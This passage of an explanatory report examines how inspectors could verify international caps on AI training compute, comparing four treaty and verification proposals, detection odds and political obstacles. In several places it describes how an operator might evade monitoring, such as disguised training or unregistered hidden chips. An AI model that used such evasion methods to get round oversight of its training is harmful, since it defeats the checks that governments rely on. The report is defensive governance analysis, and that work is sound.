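| Staff ran permitted experiments on these chips | Code, results and a person who remembers them | Nothing found | 0 |
| Someone trained a forbidden model | Traffic between racks, a rhythm in the power draw, saved weights | Nothing found so far | 0 |

The explanations cover 1.2 million hours. The 2.5 million hours still unexplained are 7.4% of the total, which is above the alarm line, so the question isn't settled. At that rate, a secret run would break the cap on day 79 instead of day 53, which leaves almost four more weeks to investigate.

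With closer access, the inspectors next search the storage for weights that match no declared model, interview the engineers who run the service, and clamp current probes onto the racks with the worst records. The probes would probably catch ordinary training. Disguised training might escape them, but it took at least 1.4 times as many chip-hours in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. A run that relied on one of those disguises therefore couldn't break the cap before about day 109, though a new disguise might take fewer chip-hours.

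The inspectors can also ask the operator to switch off 3,700 of the customer-service chips for a few days, the number that accounts for the 2.5 million hours. If those chips were busy serving customers, the service should slow down. If customers notice no change, the operator didn't need the chips for them, though the chips may only have been idle. A slight slowdown would not settle whether the chips were serving customers.

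Should they accuse the operator? Assume that one facility in a hundred hides a run, and that an excess survives this kind of investigation at 80% of guilty facilities and 10% of honest ones. The chance that this operator is guilty is then

0.01 × 0.8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7%.

If the chance of a violation is 7%, an accusation would be wrong about 13 times out of 14, but the chance is still too high for a clean report. The inspectors therefore need a third finding, "not verified", meaning that they couldn't rule out a violation. The IAEA has long needed the same distinction, and FDD (2017) stresses that a failure to meet an inspection goal isn't in itself evidence that anyone diverted material.

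A finding of "not verified" should still have consequences, or cheats would aim for it. Scher and colleagues propose that operators switch off hardware when the available methods can't give enough assurance, and that inspectors confirm it stays off. Switching off the whole facility would punish thousands of customers for a 7% suspicion, so the shutdown could be limited to 3,700 chips. Keeping those chips off for another 28 days would cost the operator about $7.5 million at $3 per chip-hour. The operator could regain use of them by bringing the next remainder below 6.6%, but the unexplained hours would stay in the running total.

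In a company case, the inspectors then report to a regulator with the power to act, which can order the shutdown and defend it in court. Under a treaty, they report to the body of member states, which may not agree on what to do. The report should separate measurements from conclusions, because a government that wants to dismiss the finding will look for an opinion to attack.

### When the two things look alike, or a state says no

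Arms inspectors have had to tell permitted objects from forbidden ones before. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says their first stages were identical. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which give off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors measured the neutrons to tell the missiles apart, with little disruption to the missile forces.

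Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent. They are considering whether a military model will behave dangerously, which is much harder to determine than how many FLOP went into it. A compute cap does have physical signs to measure, such as power and network traffic. But a run that will stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP differs from one that will continue to 2 × 10²⁵ only in its total, so no instrument could tell them apart in an afternoon.

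Even when a measurement exists, states may disagree about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. If, for illustration, ten tremors a year looked equally suspicious and one was a test, three inspections would have had a 30% chance of finding it and seven a 70% chance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

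Science didn't settle the argument, partly because a state really could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide everything else. Daley expects the same fight over compute caps, with some objections exposing real flaws and others meant only to kill the agreement. He recommends that both sides agree on which threats to test against, then publish the error ranges but not the methods of cheating.

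States may also leave a right to inspect unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" on another member's territory, and no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't issue formal challenges when a great power backs the suspect. Accusing a state is politically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access within 24 hours of a challenge, but only with the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China. Unless the rule excludes the accused state from the decision, either country could block an inspection of itself.

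After a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a monitoring network that would collect data on power, chip exports and cloud use. An anomaly in compute would automatically start an inspection. They based the design on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Permanent inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other, which suggests that remote monitoring suits a large treaty.

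Automatic triggers seem like an improvement because they make an inspection a routine event rather than an accusation. But they need careful calibration, which the proposal leaves for later. If a treaty covered 200 facilities and checked each 13 times a year, a 5% false-alarm rate would lead to 130 inspections of honest operators annually. A 1% rate would cut that to 26, but the smallest detectable run would grow from 3.3σ to about 4σ. Governments would negotiate hard over the false-alarm rate, so some of the political conflict would shift from individual accusations to the trigger formula. A state could also still refuse to admit inspectors after a trigger.

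### Assurance against secrecy

In the worked example of an alarm, each step revealed more to the inspectors than the last. They began with totals, then learned when customers sent longer prompts, when the log failed, and how many chips the service could spare. A competitor would want this information, as would a military commander if the inspections were part of a treaty.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes the trade-off for arms control as a whole: states need transparency to confirm that others comply, but the same information can give a rival a military advantage. A shared facility may also run intelligence or military work, so an inspection could expose more than model weights and customer data. Daley adds that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are.

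One might hope that better technology would ease the conflict by letting verifiers find more while seeing less. Daley's main argument is that it can do the opposite, through a loop:

1. A state fears espionage, so it limits what inspectors may see.
2. The limits leave doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Better analysis can remove some of the doubt, but it can also draw secrets out of harmless-looking data. A series of totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially beside satellite images and hiring records.
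4. The inspected state now has to assume that every reading will reveal more later, when its rival has better software, so it limits access further.
5. Politicians on the other side point to the remaining doubt and demand more access than before.

Stronger monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley discusses a treaty under which states would declare large training runs and accept monitoring of them, but the argument applies at least as well to a cap, which gives states more reason to cheat. The argument draws on the history of other weapons, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. How strong it is depends on whether a verifier can get the answer it needs without also learning other information.

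Routine checks could probably be designed to reveal very little. An operator could release a single pass or fail result every four weeks, or 13 results a year. Alarms are harder to limit, because even a false one gives the inspectors a reason to look closer, and a rival seeking secrets would benefit from frequent false alarms. This is another reason to keep the false-alarm rate low, and to allow each further step only when a less revealing one has failed to settle the suspicion.

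As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Testers would have to try to extract secrets by combining many answers, as a rival would. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that this would work against a state. Filterability also can't stop intelligence services from combining the results with what they learn elsewhere.

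Under managed access, an older approach, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. Logging off computers in a data centre would remove the evidence, so the rules need adapting. The operator might cover screens and labels and keep all customer data encrypted, while the inspectors choose which racks to test and a machine in the room gives a yes-or-no result. The memory check in the example worked this way.

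Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Suppose the verifier brings ten identical meters, and the operator picks nine at random to take apart and installs the tenth. If the verifier had hidden a spying device in one of them, the operator would have a 90% chance of finding it. This works much better for simple equipment than for a modern processor.

Companies may object to even a carefully designed inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. That would spare most companies, but it could also miss violations, since a cluster of 2,900 H100s, far from the largest, can break a 10²⁵ FLOP cap in 100 days.

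Military sites are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, and they admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair. A cheat would also have reason to use the sites with lighter checks. If a military facility with 5,000 H100s were closed to inspectors, the other side would have to assume that it could deliver 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days, which exceeds a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. A site with fewer than about 800 H100s could stay closed for a year without being able to reach that cap. For anything larger, the armed forces would have to accept limited links between their chips, sealed meters outside the building, or some other check that a foreign inspector could trust without going in.

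## The complete proposals and how ready they are

None of the checks described so far is good enough yet to verify a compute cap on its own. A government would have to choose several of them, decide who runs them, and decide what happens to a cluster that nobody can check. Four groups have published fairly complete proposals for doing this. The proposals aren't fully independent, since Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher each co-authored two of them.

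### Four packages

Baker and colleagues ask how rival states could verify any rule about the models, data and code behind large-scale AI, including a limit on the FLOP used to train a model. They don't argue for a particular cap. They propose six "layers" of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two rely on devices that a verifier attaches from outside, which are network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The system doesn't cover smaller-scale work, and large-scale work that follows the rule can continue.

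They think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and they found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified. These findings are encouraging but theoretical, drawn from the literature and 18 expert interviews. They expect that cheaters could get around the chips and devices until research makes substantial progress. The staff layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they work.

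*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, addresses a harder problem. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly make each FLOP more valuable. It also assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. If training can be spread over small data centres in this way, a system that monitors only large-scale compute use would miss violations.

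In one scheme from Harack and colleagues, operators install verification hardware with a single narrow purpose in each data centre. The states also set up a data centre that all of them have verified, which processes the sensitive records without revealing them. Secret work could then continue as long as it complied with the rules. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

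Scher and colleagues offer the only package of the four with a fixed FLOP limit and the full text of a treaty. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern it, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the owners would have to move them into monitored facilities. People could keep using today's AI models, but the treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Members would pressure non-members with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. The restrictions could last for decades.

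Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. That seems to contradict the Oxford report, which Scher also co-wrote. The two assessments probably differ because the treaty depends less on unfinished devices. Inspectors would be on site, and operators would have to switch off any hardware that the available methods couldn't verify. The treaty would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of useful new AI, the loss of America's technological lead, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets.

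Plan A comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the forecasting group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that either side's auditors could inspect. Both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. There would be no fixed FLOP limit. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other would verify the results. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, but their customers' conversations would stay private.

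The cost estimates for Plan A are low. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, after which verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. At $35,000 per chip, the example facility's 50,000 chips cost $1.75 billion, and 1% of that is about $18 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. This estimate is not independent, because the blog's writer contributed to the scenario and has recommended grants to organisations that build such technology.

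According to Astral Codex Ten, the project behind Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. In a country with a million H100s, the other 1.5% would be 15,000 chips. They could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days and 10²⁵ in about 20, so Plan A couldn't verify either limit. It aims instead to stop a secret project from overtaking the open ones. The project behind the plan calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That calculation has to account for the training methods the plan would publish, since a secret project's developers could read them too.

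In the table, "usable now" means inspectors could begin with existing tools, "prototype" means someone has built and tested a version of the main equipment, and "design only" means nobody has built the system.

| Proposal | Rule | Who inspects | What may continue | Cost and time | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on large-scale AI, including a FLOP cap | Rival states, each checking the other | Small-scale work, and large-scale work that complies | Substantial further research | Staff checks usable now; sensors and parts of taps prototype; full on-chip checks design only |
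| Harack and colleagues | Any rule on data centre computation | States, using a data centre they have all verified | Work that complies, including secret state work | Major investment; five years | Design only |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and on some research | The United States and China at first | Use of existing AI; smaller training runs | Large costs to industry; could start now and last decades | Inspections and shutdowns usable now; chip monitoring prototype |
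| Plan A | Capability ceiling that rises over time | Each country's regulator, plus the other side's auditors | Private customer service; published research | Single-digit billions of dollars; 1–2 years for the tools | Devices prototype; monitoring at scale design only |

The estimates of one to two years and of five years may be consistent, because they cover different things. A team might finish a working device in a year or two, but governments would then have to test it against skilled attackers, manufacture it in quantity and install it in every large data centre. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, hidden channels, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario nevertheless reaches worldwide enforcement in roughly three years,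 which looks too fast.

Some parts are closer to ready than others. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price upfront, or under $175,000 at the example facility. Taps on the much faster internal links would probably have to be phased in. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids any digital component that both sides would have to trust. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers mostly agree that a minimum working system should contain outside devices that can be added to existing data centres, plus a small cluster for checking declared work.

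### What a second layer adds

All these packages use several checks because one may catch what another misses. Suppose power sensors would catch a forbidden run 80% of the time and network taps would catch it 70% of the time. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) If the two fail for unrelated reasons, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 94%.

The weakest-check rule applies when a cheater can choose between routes. Here both layers cover the same route, so a cheater has to get past both.

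But the verifier can install sensors and taps only on chips it knows about. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the register is missing enough chips for a whole forbidden run, and that a cheat who has these unregistered chips will use them. The devices would not detect that run, so the overall chance of detection is 0.7 × 94%, or about 66%. The table compares three ways to improve it.

| System | All chips registered | Enough chips hidden | Overall |
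|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and taps | 94% | 0% | 66% |
| The same, plus another device that catches 70% | 98% | 0% | 69% |
| The same, plus whistleblowers who expose 30% | 96% | 30% | 76% |
| Sensors and taps, with the chance of hidden chips cut to 15% | 94% | 0% | 80% |

The extra device is more than twice as good as the whistleblower programme at catching a run on registered chips, but it adds only three points overall because, like the other devices, it can't detect a run on unregistered ones. The whistleblower programme adds ten points, even with a modest chance of a leak, because an employee can report a secret site whether or not its chips are registered. Better chip counting adds the most. Even the 80% is an average over what the verifier doesn't know, so a state that is sure it has enough hidden chips and sure its staff won't talk faces no risk from this system.

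The layers share other weaknesses besides incomplete registers. Baker and colleagues' proposal would probably need trusted clusters to analyse the sensor readings, and the same clusters might analyse data from the taps, so an operator who corrupted them could defeat both layers. Interviews and whistleblowing also tend to fail together, because a government that can frighten staff into lying to inspectors can usually also deter them from contacting them. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for technical faults but optimistic when a powerful state has years to prepare.

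### If the cap comes before the tools

A crisis might lead governments to agree on a cap while the devices are still prototypes. They would then have to shut clusters down, accept more intrusive inspections, or accept more doubt about compliance.

A shutdown is by far the easiest option to verify, but it is expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, the example facility's 108 million chip-hours are worth $324 million a quarter. If the facility stayed shut for two years until the tools were ready, its owner would lose about $2.6 billion. Three such facilities would lose nearly $8 billion, which is within the range Plan A gives for the cost of all the initial verification hardware. Paying for the tools before there is a cap would therefore be well worth the money if there is a reasonable chance that a cap is coming.

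More intrusive inspection would let the chips keep running. Inspectors could live at the site, read the workload log and the code, and question staff at any time. A domestic regulator could do all of this. Rival states would be very unlikely to accept it from each other, but foreign inspectors could count chips, watch the doors and check the wiring while the host country's regulator read the code. The foreign side would still have to trust that regulator about what the chips were computing, which is the hardest question.

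Governments could also keep the cap and admit that they can't enforce it precisely. At the example facility, where a year's accounts have a 6% error, a legal limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would mostly deter violations several times that size. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the undetected runs would be, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model.

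An operator can combine these options within one building. It could keep serving customers on chips with restricted links, allow resident inspectors into the research clusters, and switch off the clusters that neither method covers. This would cost much less than closing everything. It would also give the operator a reason to help inspectors finish their tools, because each improvement would allow it to switch more chips back on.

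A government could also begin with a rule that requires less precision. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. One of his interim ideas is to require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research and development. At the example facility, 20% could still deliver 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter, so the rule wouldn't enforce a per-model cap. But it would make companies keep the accounts needed to enforce a stricter cap, and auditors could practise on them while mistakes mattered less.

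### What governments and companies had agreed by early December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor that tests both, and an independent committee of each company's board that reviews the findings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

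Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, which the White House published and Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They should have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting by then.

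Nothing in these descriptions requires anyone to count FLOP. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access computer systems without authorization. The companies also hire their own auditors. Still, a company with an auditor and a board committee has somewhere to send compute accounts if a law later requires them, which most companies lacked in the summer. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

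The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to check a provider's figure for training compute, but the Act sets no cap for it to enforce.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about verifying compute caps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the White House said a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of its aims, given before Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. Bessent said the two sides want to prevent misunderstandings,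 share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

None of those aims involves capping compute or letting anyone into a data centre. The incident channel could still be useful under a later cap, because a state could use it to explain an odd reading before the other side made an accusation. Friedman, who is sceptical of a grand bargain, thinks hotlines, mutual notifications and managed access to civilian clusters would be worthwhile. He would start with narrow obligations and concessions that each side could reverse.

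Research on the tools depends partly on private donors, and total spending is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American defence research agency, could pay for it. Fist and colleagues recommend that American policy speed up the development of verification technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for more teams to build complete designs, and for a red team (specialists who try to defeat a system) that controls its own tests and publishes failures. Amodo builds such hardware and would benefit from the money, but its request for published failures is a good one because most error rates in this field come from the people who invented the method.

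### Would it amount to mass surveillance?

A system that tracks every AI chip and questions researchers about their work could give a government a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation, and concentrate information and power. They also note that if interviewers used improved lie detection, governments could abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty they propose creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the current path is riskier.

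The usual reply is that the system would watch a few thousand buildings at most, not ordinary people. Baker and colleagues would also keep data confidential during checks and require several parties to approve any use of a device that can shut chips down. Plan A would keep what people type to chatbots private. This is a fairly strong answer for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP today, because reaching that cap takes about 2,900 H100s, which nobody has at home.

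The plan gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. If governments keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, the rules eventually reach university laboratories and small firms. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once people can train a dangerous model on academic hardware, agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible, and that stopping technology from reaching that point might take measures that look authoritarian. It concludes that a deal should achieve its purpose within a few decades. A commenter on the blog adds that, under the plan, consumer computing might be restricted only if demand for it grows rapidly. That limits the objection but doesn't answer it, since such growth is quite possible.

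The objection is stronger against restrictions on research. To enforce a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, officials would have to use interviews and informants to find out what scientists are working on. Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods would avoid much of that questioning, but only for companies that obey it.

### Would it favour cheats?

Critics also worry that honest countries would slow down while dishonest ones carried on in secret. That worry is justified when no one verifies the restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

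With verification, a country that cheats can use only the chips it can hide, which is 15,000 in the example of a country with a million H100s. Without an agreement, the same country could openly use all million, or 67 times as many. A government that fears its rival's AI is therefore probably safer with an imperfect agreement than with none, at least at the start. The advantage shrinks if published methods keep improving. If they improve by a factor of three a year, 15,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would take 135,000 with today's methods. A rising ceiling lets the open projects improve as well, but under a permanent ban only the cheat improves, so Scher and colleagues' treaty needs much better detection than Plan A.

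A deal could also collapse. Chips would keep accumulating while it lasted, and Kokotajlo thinks a race that restarted later might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute. His team proposes making new data centres easy to destroy if the agreement fails, for instance by building American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Friedman convincingly objects that this would tempt each side to strike or seize the other's data centres first, especially during a false alarm. A cap on the total number of chips would address the same problem with less danger, but it would give up much of the growth expected under Plan A.

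Friedman mainly argues that verification gives neither the United States nor China a reason to sign. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Astral Codex Ten agrees that Plan A would benefit China, but counts this as a reason for China to accept, since the side that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. Plan A's team thinks it will probably not happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives something like it a 5% to 20% chance, while Friedman gives the members' individual estimates as 3% to 15%. He adds that, by the team's analysis, an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

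Better instruments would raise those odds only for governments that already want a deal but doubt they could trust it. An American president who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might well give up a lead of several months to reduce that risk. A president who thinks the chance is near zero would see no reason to do so, however good the inspections were.
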